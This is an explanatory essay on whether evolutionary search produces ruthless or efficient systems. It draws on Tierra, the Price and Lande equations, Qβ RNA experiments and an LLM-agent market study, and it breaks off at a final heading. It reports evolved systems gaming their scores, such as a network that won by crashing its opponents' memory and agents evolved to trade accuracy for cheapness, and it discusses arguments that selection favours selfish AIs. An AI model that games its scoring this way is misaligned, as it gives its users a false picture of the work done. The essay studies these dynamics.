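# Does evolutionary search produce ruthlessly efficient systems?

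## How evolutionary search works and what the worry is

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good designs by imitating breeding. A computer holds a population of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the better ones with small changes, discards the worse ones and repeats. Engineers use it for hard design problems. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes a satellite antenna as perhaps its most famous product. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, credit him with suggesting that intelligent machines would be too difficult to design by hand, and that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them instead.

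These algorithms copy natural selection, which has had some unpleasant results, such as cuckoos, parasites and lions that kill other lions' cubs. It has also produced ants, which cooperate on a large scale. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the artificial version tends to produce systems that waste nothing and give nothing to others.

### The loop

For example, a cleaning robot might work in a flat with six rooms, following a plan written as a string of six digits. A 1 in the third place means the robot enters room 3, and a 0 means it stays out. Rooms 1 to 4 are dirty, and rooms 5 and 6 are clean. The designer awards 3 points for every dirty room cleaned and subtracts 1 for every room entered, because entering a room drains the battery. Each dirty room entered therefore adds 2 to the score, and each clean room entered subtracts 1. The best plan is 111100, which scores 8. The algorithm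 isn't given this plan and starts from four random strings.

| Generation | Members, with scores in brackets | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 110010 (3), B 001101 (3), C 100011 (0), D 010001 (1) | 1.75 |
| 2 | A 110010 (3), B 001101 (3), E 110101 (5), F 001010 (1) | 3.00 |
| 3 | B 001101 (3), E 110101 (5), G 111100 (8), H 000101 (1) | 4.25 |

After scoring the strings, the algorithm chooses the parents, which in this example are the top two, A and B. It then recombines them by cutting both strings after the third digit and swapping the tails, which gives the children E and F. These replace C and D. E is better than either parent and F is worse than both, but the algorithm can't distinguish them until it scores them.

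The second round repeats the first with a different cut. E is now on top, and a coin toss picks B over A for the other place. Cutting after the second digit gives 111101 and 000101. This time a mutation, a random change to a single digit, turns the last 1 of the first child into a 0. The result is G, the perfect plan. (Two rounds is very lucky, even for a problem this small.)

Taking the top two is a harsh way to choose parents. In a common, milder method, member *i* becomes a parent with probability *f*ᵢ / Σ*f*, its own score divided by the total. In generation 1, A and B would each have had a 3/7 chance and D a 1/7 chance, so D's string might have been passed on. The selection method is one of the design choices Winfield lists, along with population size, number of generations, what the genome encodes and what the score rewards. These choices vary widely. One experiment on the evolution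 of backbones bred three swimming robots at a time for ten generations, while another, on foraging, ran a population of 1,000 for 300 generations.

A variant's *fitness* is the average number of copies it leaves in the next generation. The *scoring rule* is the measure a designer uses to decide which candidates to copy. In the example, D had a score of 1 in the first round but a fitness of 0, because it left no copies. A survived and supplied half of each of two children, so it had a fitness of 2. Much of the literature calls the scoring rule a "fitness function", and some of it uses "fitness" for the score itself.

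Floreano and Keller describe real wheeled robots whose genomes set the strengths of the connections between eight distance sensors and two wheels. The experimenters scored 80 robots at a time on how well they moved through a looping maze, and within 100 generations most of them drove without collisions. The best ones also drove with their better-equipped side in front, although the score did not include direction. Selection did not push their speed to its limit, and they drove at about half of their maximum. When the experimenters forced them to go faster, they hit the walls because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds.

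### Where the score comes from

The cleaning robot and the maze robots evolved under a designer's scoring rule. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding. The designer, like a breeder, decides what counts as good, and the rule applies that decision automatically. If the outcome is bad, the designer can change the rule or stop.

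Evolution can also happen without anyone writing a score. It needs only that members of a population differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that some variants spread faster than others. Self-copying programs in a computer's memory can meet all three conditions. The classic case is Tierra, a virtual computer built by the ecologist Tom Ray, in which such programs competed for memory and processor time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that copied faster spread first, followed by parasites, which needed other programs in order to reproduce, then parasites of the parasites, and later programs that cooperated. Ray had not specified any of these outcomes. Since thrift, exploitation and cooperation all arose in one system with one kind of scarcity, we should be cautious about predicting a single character for evolved systems.

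Even in these systems, designers keep some control. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* points out that in Avida, another platform for digital organisms, reproductive success emerges from the model, but copying still mostly follows rules the modeller wrote. The degree of human control is now also at issue in arguments about AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, adopt the terms "breeder" for settings under human control and "ecosystem" for open ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that even breeding can go wrong, because tests of behaviour may miss rare failures.

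Contests differ from both arrangements because a design's score depends on its opponents, as a chess program's record does. The plan 111100 scores 8 whatever the other three plans do. Floreano and Keller describe a contest between predator and prey robots. A predator scored more the sooner it touched its prey, and the prey scored more the longer it stayed free. The prey could drive twice as fast, while the predator could see much farther. At first both kinds turned on the spot. Then the prey began speeding around the arena and the predators began intercepting them. The predators almost always caught the prey before reaching a wall, so they lost the ability to avoid walls. The prey then began to wait and back away. Later the predators parked against a wall, where the prey's sensors could hardly detect them, and let the prey come to them. No strategy lasted, and a contest like this has no fixed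 best design for the search to settle on. The scoring rule also makes one side's loss the other's gain.

### The worry, and the two claims inside it

The strongest form of the worry is that selection keeps whatever spreads. A variant that uses time, energy or memory to help others has less left for making copies of itself. A competitor that accepts the help and offers none will leave more copies, so the helpers dwindle, however much good they do.

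This can happen quickly. Suppose that half of a large population are helpers. Their help benefits everybody equally, but each helper leaves a tenth fewer copies than it otherwise would. Because both kinds receive the same benefit, it doesn't affect the ratio of helpers to non-helpers, which shrinks by a tenth each generation. After 50 generations, only about one member in 200 is a helper, even if the help made the whole population vastly better off.

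Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses lions to make the same point. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so males often kill cubs that other males have fathered. A gene that made a male care for all cubs would leave him with fewer of his own, so the gene would not last. Hendrycks argues that competition will act on AI systems in the same way. *The Selfish Machine* disputes that conclusion but accepts much of the premise, calling natural selection "a ruthlessly competitive process" in which altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions.

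However, this arithmetic depends on certain conditions, chiefly that the benefit of helping falls equally on helpers and non-helpers. The benefit no longer cancels if it falls more often on other helpers, because partners tend to share the same variant (which biologists call relatedness), or if those who receive help return it. The worry is valid for the case described, but how often real evolving populations resemble that case is an empirical question.

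Another problem is that "ruthlessly efficient" combines two claims. A system is *efficient* if it uses less of some named resource for a given result. It is *ruthless* if it raises its own fitness in ways that harm others or set back aims that nobody scored. The two properties need not occur together, though people often assume they do.

A second experiment with the maze robots produced efficiency without ruthlessness. Floreano and Keller describe robots with a simulated battery that lasted 50 control cycles. Each trial lasted 150, so a robot had to recharge at least twice to keep moving until the end. It recharged by driving over a black patch in a corner, called the nest. The score rewarded fast wheels and distance from the walls, so time in the nest added almost nothing to it. After 200 generations, the best robots roamed widely, returned with about a tenth of their charge left, and stayed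 only long enough to turn round. This was an impressively efficient use of time, and it harmed no one because the score didn't depend on another robot's loss.

The opposite case comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students had to enter programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network. Lehman and colleagues report that it won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The strategy was ruthless but not efficient, because it won by making the match use an enormous amount of memory.

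A recent experiment with language models shows why the definition of efficiency has to mention a *given result*. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set populations of 20 agents to work on arithmetic problems. The agents were copies of one model and differed only in their written instructions. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with altered versions of a profitable survivor's instructions. One market charged for each token, the fragment of text in which such models read and write. Over 25 rounds, average output there fell from 309 tokens per problem to 160, but accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%. Dividing average output by accuracy gives a rough figure of 835 tokens per correct answer at the start and 1,600 at the end. A second market fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens. Average output there rose from 312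 tokens to 443, but the agents got 94% of answers right, so tokens per correct answer fell from about 840 to about 470. Populations under no selection drifted in the same direction, though not significantly, so selection may not explain all of this improvement. The charge for tokens made agents write less without making them efficient, and they became ruthless, in the broad sense of the word, towards accuracy, which nobody was paying for.

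### Effects, not motives

A system can behave in a "ruthless" or "selfish" way without having any particular state of mind. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has no intentions but makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) imagines AI managers that lay off thousands of workers without believing that they have done anything wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues provide a clearer demonstration because they designed their experiment to rule out motives. They never told the agents how the market paid, gave them no feedback and left them no memory between rounds, so no agent could have decided to sacrifice accuracy for money. The population changed because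 agents with terse instructions stayed solvent.

The same goes for kinder words such as *cooperation* and *altruism*. Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another, whether or not it costs the actor. Altruism is behaviour that raises another's fitness while lowering the actor's own direct fitness, meaning the copies it leaves itself, not counting those its relatives leave. *War and peace*, a paper on social interactions in infections, sets out the biologist Bill Hamilton's classification, which sorts behaviour purely by its consequences for reproduction. Behaviour is mutual benefit if both sides gain, selfishness if only the actor gains, altruism if only the recipient gains, and spite if both lose. Floreano and Keller report that robots with fewer than 15 neurons, which presumably no one would call kind, have evolved altruism in this sense.

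Papers use "cooperation" in different enough senses to cause confusion. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* uses it in the broad sense given here. Floreano and Keller restrict it to acts from which both sides gain. *The evolution of adhesiveness as a social adaptation* requires a personal loss and then examines whether the cooperator recovers it. Someone who reports that "cooperation evolved" may therefore mean that a behaviour spread because both sides gained, which is unsurprising, or something that needs explaining, such as help given at a personal loss.

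Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that selection by itself does not imply selfishness, and that everything depends on the pressures and who controls them. That is plausible, but only useful once the pressures are specified. Some come from the scoring: which traits the score counts, which uncounted traits change along with them (a relationship the Price equation describes exactly), whether using a resource lowers the score, and whether exploiting a loophole scores higher than doing the intended task. It also matters whether a reward goes to one member or its whole team, whether teammates carry the same variant, and whether partners meet again or know each other's record. Finally, it matters who controls the copying. A laboratory that trains neural networks in populations may control it completely, but if the systems can copy themselves, there may be nobody in control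 of it.

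## How selection changes scored and unscored traits

How helpful a population becomes depends on which members leave the most copies and on whether the copies resemble their originals. In 1970 George Price combined these two factors in one equation. It applies to any measurable trait, including traits that nobody scores, so it can show how selection for one trait changes another.

### The Price equation

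Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, thought it surprising that nobody seemed to have noticed so simple a relation before. In current notation it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here *z* is a member's value on some trait, such as helpfulness, and *w* is its fitness, the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. In the last term, Δz (without the bar) is the difference between a parent's trait value and the average value among its copies, and E is an average over the parents.

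Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the equation's covariance part "selection" and the other part "transmission". Selection changes how common each kind of member is, and transmission covers everything else, mainly copies that differ systematically from their originals.

Suppose that four agents either help others (1) or don't (0), and that helping costs them copies.

| Agent | Helpfulness *z* | Copies *w* | *w* × *z* |
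|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The covariance is 0.5 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.5. Dividing by the mean fitness of 2 gives −0.25. If every copy is exact, the transmission term is zero, and the share of helpers falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Counting gives the same answer, since two of the eight copies are helpers.

If copying is unreliable, and one of A's three copies and one of B's turn out helpful, Δz is 1/3 and *w* × Δz is 1 for both A and B. The average of *w* × Δz over the four agents is 0.5, which becomes 0.25 after division by the mean fitness. This cancels the −0.25 from selection, so the share of helpers stays at one half. Anyone who looked only at that share would think that helping didn't affect how many copies an agent leaves, when helpers leave a third as many as the others.

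The selection term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates relative fitness (fitness divided by its average) to the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the slope is −1. If all agents have the same trait value, the variance is zero and so is the selection term. Selection also slows as one variant takes over, because the variance shrinks. If helpers keep leaving one copy each and the other agents three, with exact copying, the share of helpers falls from 0.25 to 0.10 in the next generation and then to about 0.04.

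The derivation doesn't require genes. In one of Price's own examples, students' chances of finishing a university course depend on their IQ, and the equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who start and those who finish. The transmission term accounts for any change in IQ caused by the course. The "offspring" can also be robots or written instructions for a language model.

Some biologists find the equation empty. Gardner reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the football joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. Both sides agree that the equation predicts nothing on its own, because it needs the copy numbers as inputs, which have to come from an experiment or a model. But it does define what a claim about selection has to show. Anyone who says that selection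 favours ruthless systems is claiming that ruthlessness and fitness have a positive covariance in some population, which can be true in one population and not in another.

### Why average fitness can fall

The trait in the equation can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is just its variance, so if the copies have the same fitness as their originals, the equation shrinks to:

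Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Harris (2026) derives this in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* as a version of what the statistician R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, fitness has a variance of 1 and a mean of 2, so mean fitness should rise by 0.5. It does, because three quarters of the next generation leave three copies each and one quarter leave one, which averages 2.5. A variance is never negative, so under these conditions mean fitness can't fall. Fisher compared his theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

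Evolution improves things only under strict conditions. Without mutation, the population can only converge on the best variant it already contains. The cleaning robot's four starting plans had an average score of 1.75. If the algorithm had only copied them in proportion to their scores, the expected average would have risen to about 2.7 in one generation, but it could never have passed 3, the best score among the original four. The plan that scored 8 required recombination and a mutation.

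But mutation also breaks the theorem, because it brings back the transmission term. Most mutations in organisms lower fitness, so this term is usually negative. In the four-agent example, if one of A's copies and one of B's again turn into helpers, which leave only one copy each, then half of the offspring leave three copies and half leave one. Mean fitness stays at 2 instead of rising by 0.5. In Harris's standard biological model, a population settles where selection raises fitness as fast as mutation lowers it, which may be below the highest possible fitness. Harris is mainly interested in AI systems that design their own successors. The theorem guarantees even less for these systems, because the changes from parent to offspring could be large and directed.

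Mean fitness can fall even when every copy is exact. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that readers had misunderstood Fisher's theorem for forty years. Fisher meant only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection, with conditions held as they were a moment earlier. He counted everything else as environmental change, including the effects that members of a population have on each other. Price concluded that actual mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

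*The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) illustrates this with selfishness, which the four-agent example can show in numbers. If *p* is the share of helpers and every agent benefits from their help, a non-helper leaves 1 + 4*p* copies and a helper leaves 4*p* − 1. When *p* is one half, a non-helper leaves 3 copies and a helper leaves 1, as before. After one generation *p* falls to one quarter, and the numbers fall to 2 and 0. Mean fitness drops from 2 to 1.5. Selection contributed +0.5, the amount the theorem requires, but the loss of help reduced every agent's copies by one. Selection has therefore made this population more selfish and less productive.

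This can't happen to the cleaning robots, because a plan's score does not depend on the other plans. If the average score falls, the cause must be bad mutations, unlucky draws or a change in the scoring rule. When members affect each other's success, even steady selection for the fittest individuals is not evidence that the population as a whole is doing better.

### Traits that nobody scored

Price's covariance measures how closely a trait is associated with fitness, whether or not the trait causes that fitness. A trait that does nothing for fitness will still spread if it tends to occur in the same members as a trait that increases it. Biologists call the resulting change a *correlated response*.

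The standard way to calculate it is Lande's equation, after the biologist Russell Lande. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, gives it as Δz̄ = Gβ. Here Δz̄ is a list of changes, one for each trait. The list β, called the selection gradient, gives the effect of each trait on relative fitness when the other traits stay fixed. G is a table, or matrix, of the heritable variation in the population. Its diagonal holds the variance of each trait, and its other entries hold the covariances between traits. For two traits, the equation becomes:

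Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

For example, a company might breed delivery robots for speed. Speed has a variance of 4, and its covariance with care for parcels is −2, because faster robots tend to be rougher. Each extra point of speed raises relative fitness by 0.05, and care has no effect on fitness. Speed then rises by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points per generation. Care still changes by −2 × 0.05 = −0.1 points per generation, because it covaries with speed.

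Giving an aim some weight in the score doesn't guarantee that it will improve, or even hold steady. If each point of care raises relative fitness by only 0.02, care still falls by 0.04 points per generation, because the indirect loss of 0.1 outweighs the direct gain of 0.06. The company has to raise the reward to about 0.033 to keep care steady, and speed then improves by 0.13 points per generation instead of 0.2.

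Something similar happens in nature. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) describes 94 bugs that a storm left on the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 of them alive. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than average, but when Holsinger's analysis held the other measurements constant, a larger thorax improved a bug's chances. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, which were a serious handicap.

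Over many generations these side effects can add up. Holsinger also discusses the biologist Stevan Arnold's data on Californian garter snakes. Inland snakes have about 16 more vertebrae in the body than coastal ones and about 10 more in the tail. On Arnold's figures, direct selection accounts for 91% of the body difference but only 51% of the tail difference. The other 49% of the tail difference was a side effect of selection on the body. These percentages assume that selection caused the whole difference and that G stayed the same.

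The second assumption is doubtful. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (Zu, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) tested Lande's equation on *Brassica rapa*, a fast-growing plant. Breeders had selected one set of lines only for tallness and another only for shortness. The study compared the equation's predictions with the changes in height and 15 other traits, most of them scent compounds. All 15 covaried positively with height, so they should have increased in the tall lines and decreased in the short ones. Most of the scent compounds did, but the flowers became larger in the short lines and hardly changed in the tall ones. Selection had also used up most of the heritable variation in height in the tall lines, reducing it from about 23 cm² to about 2.8 cm². The equation is therefore a fair guide to the direction of change over a few generations,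 but covariances measured today may be a poor guide to change in the distant future.

G includes only heritable variation. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) separates selection, which changes a population within one generation, from the evolutionary response, which depends on what offspring inherit. If the fast robots are rough only because they work on bumpy streets, breeding from them won't make the next generation rougher.

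### When the copying itself has a direction

Even without selection, a trait can change steadily if mutations tend to push it in one direction. This tendency, called a *mutation bias*, contributes to the transmission term. According to *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, researchers have mostly neglected that term or assumed that it works against adaptation.

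The effect of a mutation bias depends partly on how many mutations are available. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes simulations of evolving proteins in which researchers varied the mutation supply, which is the population size multiplied by the mutation rate. At a supply of about one in 10,000, each kind of mutation took over in proportion to how often it arose. At high supply, the bias had no influence. One plausible reason is that when useful mutations are rare, the first to arise can spread before a competing one appears, whereas with a large supply the best one can win even if it rarely arises.

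A mutation bias can also change which improvements a population can find. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about 54% of single-letter mutations are transitions, compared with the 33% that unbiased mutation would produce. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, engineered strains in which that share ranged from 2% to 97%. They were testing the idea that a population that has used up the good mutations of its usual kind will find more good mutations if the bias reverses.

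The issue is more pressing when a language model produces the mutations, as it now does in many evolutionary algorithms. A model rewriting text makes some kinds of changes more often than others, and their effects shouldn't be expected to average out to zero. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) splits any change in a population's average traits into four components. The "force" is the slope of fitness with respect to each trait, which is Lande's β. The "metric" is the covariance matrix, which turns the force into change in the traits. The "bias" is change that happens in copying, and the "noise" is chance. An experimenter can measure the bias by removing the force and repeating the run enough times for the noise to average out. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does this for computer programs by having a language model mutate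 them repeatedly without selection.

### A market that paid for silence

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market that combined two kinds of selection, a pair of linked traits, and a control group with no selection.

The 20 agents in each run were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. The experiment evolved their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. The ancestral prompt told the agent, in two sentences, that it worked for an arithmetic service and should submit its answer with a particular tool. To mutate a prompt, the experimenters asked the same model to vary it, without hinting at what would count as an improvement. In each round, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

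Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. They paid 500 units for each wrong answer in one market and 1 unit per token of output in the other. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a mutated prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

In the market with the fine, an agent breaks even if it gets 80% of its answers right. In the market with the token charge, it breaks even at 100 tokens. The average agent at the start got 37% right and used about 310 tokens, so it lost a little over 200 units a round in either market and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. The two markets were about equally hard to survive in at first, but selection pushed in opposite directions, toward accuracy under the fine and toward fewer tokens under the charge.

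The experimenters ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version, with no payments or bankruptcies, ten times. In each of its rounds, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with mutated copies of agents also chosen at random.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
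| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The collapse in accuracy under the token charge is a correlated response. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within each of the three conditions, it was between 0.78 and 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral populations as in the others, so selection did not create it. It arises because such models are much better at long multiplication when they write out the steps. The experimenters had switched off the model's separate mode for thinking before it answers, so an agent that wrote little had almost nowhere to work through those steps.

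In the market with fines, the agents' final prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step". In the market that charged for tokens, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Nobody had asked for silence, but the rewriting model happened to produce some prompts that discouraged step-by-step working, and selection kept them.

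The runs with the token charge also ended with far fewer family lines than the neutral runs. In eight of the ten, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, where chance alone reduced the 20 founding lines to about seven. When one line takes over, its other peculiarities spread with it, whether or not they are useful. An unscored trait can also become common this way, without any lasting connection to success.

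Pilgrim and colleagues write that the resulting agents, which were cheap to run and mostly useless to customers, resemble the selfish systems that Hendrycks warned about. The comparison fits their behaviour, but these agents had no rivals to cheat or harm, and they prospered only because buyers paid in full for wrong answers. They would have failed quickly if buyers had checked the arithmetic. Pilgrim and colleagues make much the same point, and add that in some fields nobody can check the work, or nobody does.

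### What the neutral runs add

Accuracy in the neutral populations rose from 38% to 67% without selection for improvement, and output grew by 73 tokens. The experimenters chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy, so there was no systematic covariance between a prompt and its fitness. A consistent trend across the ten runs would therefore have to come from the transmission term. The source is probably the rewriting model, which may tend to add detail to prompts and so encourage agents to show their working.

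It is uncertain whether there was a consistent trend. The rise in accuracy has a *p*-value of 0.039, which would be significant by the usual standard if it were the only test. But the paper reports twelve tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. After correction for this, the value is 0.117, which is not significant. The rise in token use is not significant with or without the correction. With only ten runs, these results are weak evidence for a bias, but they don't prove that there was none, and Pilgrim and colleagues say that they cannot rule one out.

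The right baseline for the two markets' final results is therefore the neutral populations, not the starting point. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral populations, which had no fines, so perhaps half of the rise would have happened anyway. This estimate is crude because selection also affects which prompts get rewritten. The market's final accuracy was 94%, against 67% in the neutral populations, a statistically significant difference. Token use did not differ significantly (443 against 383), so there is no good evidence that the fines made agents write more.

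The effect of the token charge is the most secure result in the paper, and it looks larger when compared with the neutral runs. Under the charge, accuracy fell by 27 points from the start but ended 57 points below that of the neutral populations, and token use ended at less than half of theirs. If the rewriting model was biased towards longer working, selection overcame that bias and made the working much shorter.

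The mutation supply may help explain why the bias could matter more in the market with fines. Once most agents there were getting more than 80% of their answers right, few went bankrupt, and on average only 0.74 agents left per round. That comes to about 19 new prompts over a 25-round run. The token charge removed 1.99 agents per round, which made room for about 50 new prompts per run. The comparison with the protein simulations is loose, but a search that tries only 19 variants will depend heavily on which variants its source tends to produce.

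Other experiments of this kind have often lacked such a control. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes studied the evolution of cooperation among language-model agents. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that this study could not rule out that a bias in how the agents' strategies changed between generations had caused its results. When a population of language models becomes kinder or nastier over time, the cause may be selection or the way the model rewrites strategies.

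### If the market had charged for both

The experiment used one model and one type of problem, and the experimenters adjusted several settings in a pilot before the main runs. They chose arithmetic because the link between written working and accuracy was already well known. The experiment therefore shows that selection can change an unscored trait when it is strongly linked to a scored one. It does not show how often such links occur or how easily anyone could spot them in advance. The agents also never met, traded or communicated, so the results do not show how they would have treated each other.

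The most important gap is that no market priced both traits. Real customers usually care about both cost and quality, and Lande's equation suggests that the outcome would then depend on the relative prices. The published averages allow a rough estimate. The final agents in the market with fines used 283 more tokens per problem than those in the market with the token charge, and their accuracy was 84 percentage points higher. At 1 unit per token, the extra tokens cost less than the fines they avoid if the fine for a wrong answer is more than about 340 units. Careful agents should therefore beat silent ones when the fine is 500 but lose to them when it is 200, even though every mistake would still be fined.

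This estimate compares only two kinds of agent, and a correlation of 0.82 allows for others. Some prompts might produce short working that is nearly always right. Neither actual market gave such prompts a particular advantage, because one put no price on length and the other put none on mistakes. A market with both prices would favour them, if the rewriting model ever produced any.

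## When selection makes systems leaner and when it does not

The simulated market made its agents terse only when it charged them for tokens. Among self-copying molecules and programs, a longer one usually takes longer to copy, and a variant that finishes sooner can start its next copy sooner. Selection then favors shorter variants. Two classic experiments, one in a test tube and one in a computer, show how short replicators can become under this pressure. In other experiments, length carried no penalty or gave programs some benefit, and the evolved systems grew.

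### A virus that lost its genes

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. Inside a bacterium, the RNA needs genes for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. The researchers removed that need by putting the RNA in a tube with ready-made replicase and the four building blocks of RNA. They gave it 20 minutes to multiply, then moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers and gradually shortened the time between transfers to 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first.

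After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its length. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, it had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. It needed that sequence because, as Mills and colleagues point out, the enzyme can't fully copy random fragments of the viral RNA, however short they are.

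The final molecule multiplied 15 times as fast as the original, partly because it was shorter. It was 17% of the original length, so a given amount of RNA contained about six times as many molecules. The replicase also made RNA 2.6 times as fast from the new molecule as from the original, and multiplying the two factors gives about 15. Mills and colleagues suggest that, besides getting shorter, the molecule had become better at interacting with the replicase.

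The scarce resource in these tubes was time, but Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, made a material scarce instead. They cut CTP, one of the four building blocks, first to a fiftieth and then to a hundredth of its usual level. At the lower level, a variant that had evolved with plentiful supplies grew at only 5% of its normal rate. After 50 transfers, selection had produced a variant that doubled every 1.16 minutes under the shortage, compared with 1.81 minutes for the older variant. The new variant was not significantly shorter, and CTP supplied 24.8% of its building blocks, the same share as in the older one, even though a shorter molecule or one with less CTP might seem better suited to the shortage.

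The new variant also grew faster than the older one when any of the other three building blocks was scarce. Levisohn and Spiegelman thought its folded shape might help the enzyme work when supplies were low, though they had not yet tested this. Selection had made the molecule better at copying itself during a shortage without reducing the amount of material in each copy, so we can't assume that systems will evolve to use less of a resource when it is scarce.

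The shortened RNA in Spiegelman's experiment harmed no other molecule by losing its replicase gene, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes a later system in which the molecules must supply it instead, and "host" RNA carries the gene for the key part of the replicase. RNA without a working copy of the gene appears spontaneously in this system, and it is a parasite because it replicates with enzyme that the hosts provide.

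### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra's programs also became shorter by using other programs' code. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, in which programs take turns on the processor. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and only copied itself. When the memory is 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that make errors are deleted sooner. A program can't overwrite its neighbours, but it can read and run their code. To find a part of its own code, it searches for a marker, a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and takes the nearest match.

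The typical parasite arose from a single flipped bit. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying code and 1110 marks the end of the program. A mutation in instruction 42 turns the 1100 into 1110. The program then measures its own length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring has no copying code. When the offspring searches for that code, the search continues into the surrounding memory. If an intact program lies within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the offspring runs that program's copying code and reproduces.

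The parasite therefore saved code by exploiting its hosts. It was quicker to copy because it left out code that they still had to carry. It ran the borrowed code in its own processor time, and Ray reports that the hosts suffered only from the extra competition. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find any copying code, made errors and were deleted, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, these cycles continued indefinitely.

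With mutation on, other kinds of program followed.

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own code, and the 45-instruction parasites die out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Lives alongside the resistant hosts |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Runs its own code and takes over parasites' processor time |
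| Cooperator | 61 | Needs a similar program next to it |
| Cheat | 27 | Sits between cooperators and intercepts their processing |

The hyperparasite is the clearest case of a longer program beating shorter ones. It was 80 instructions long, and it drove parasites about half its length to extinction. When a parasite ran the hyperparasite's copying code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyperparasite's, and from then on the parasite's processor copied the hyperparasite.

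Once the parasites had gone, the remaining programs were closely related, and cooperators took over. During its copying cycle, a cooperator jumps to a marker at the end of a program, where its own code has run out. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at that neighbour's end and processing continues into the cooperator's own beginning. Without such a neighbour, it can't reproduce. Ray thinks cooperation spread because it let programs shrink. Cooperators used markers of three digits instead of four and were 24% shorter than the ancestor. The pressure to save instructions, which had earlier favoured parasites, favoured cooperators until cheats invaded.

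### The rule that set the price

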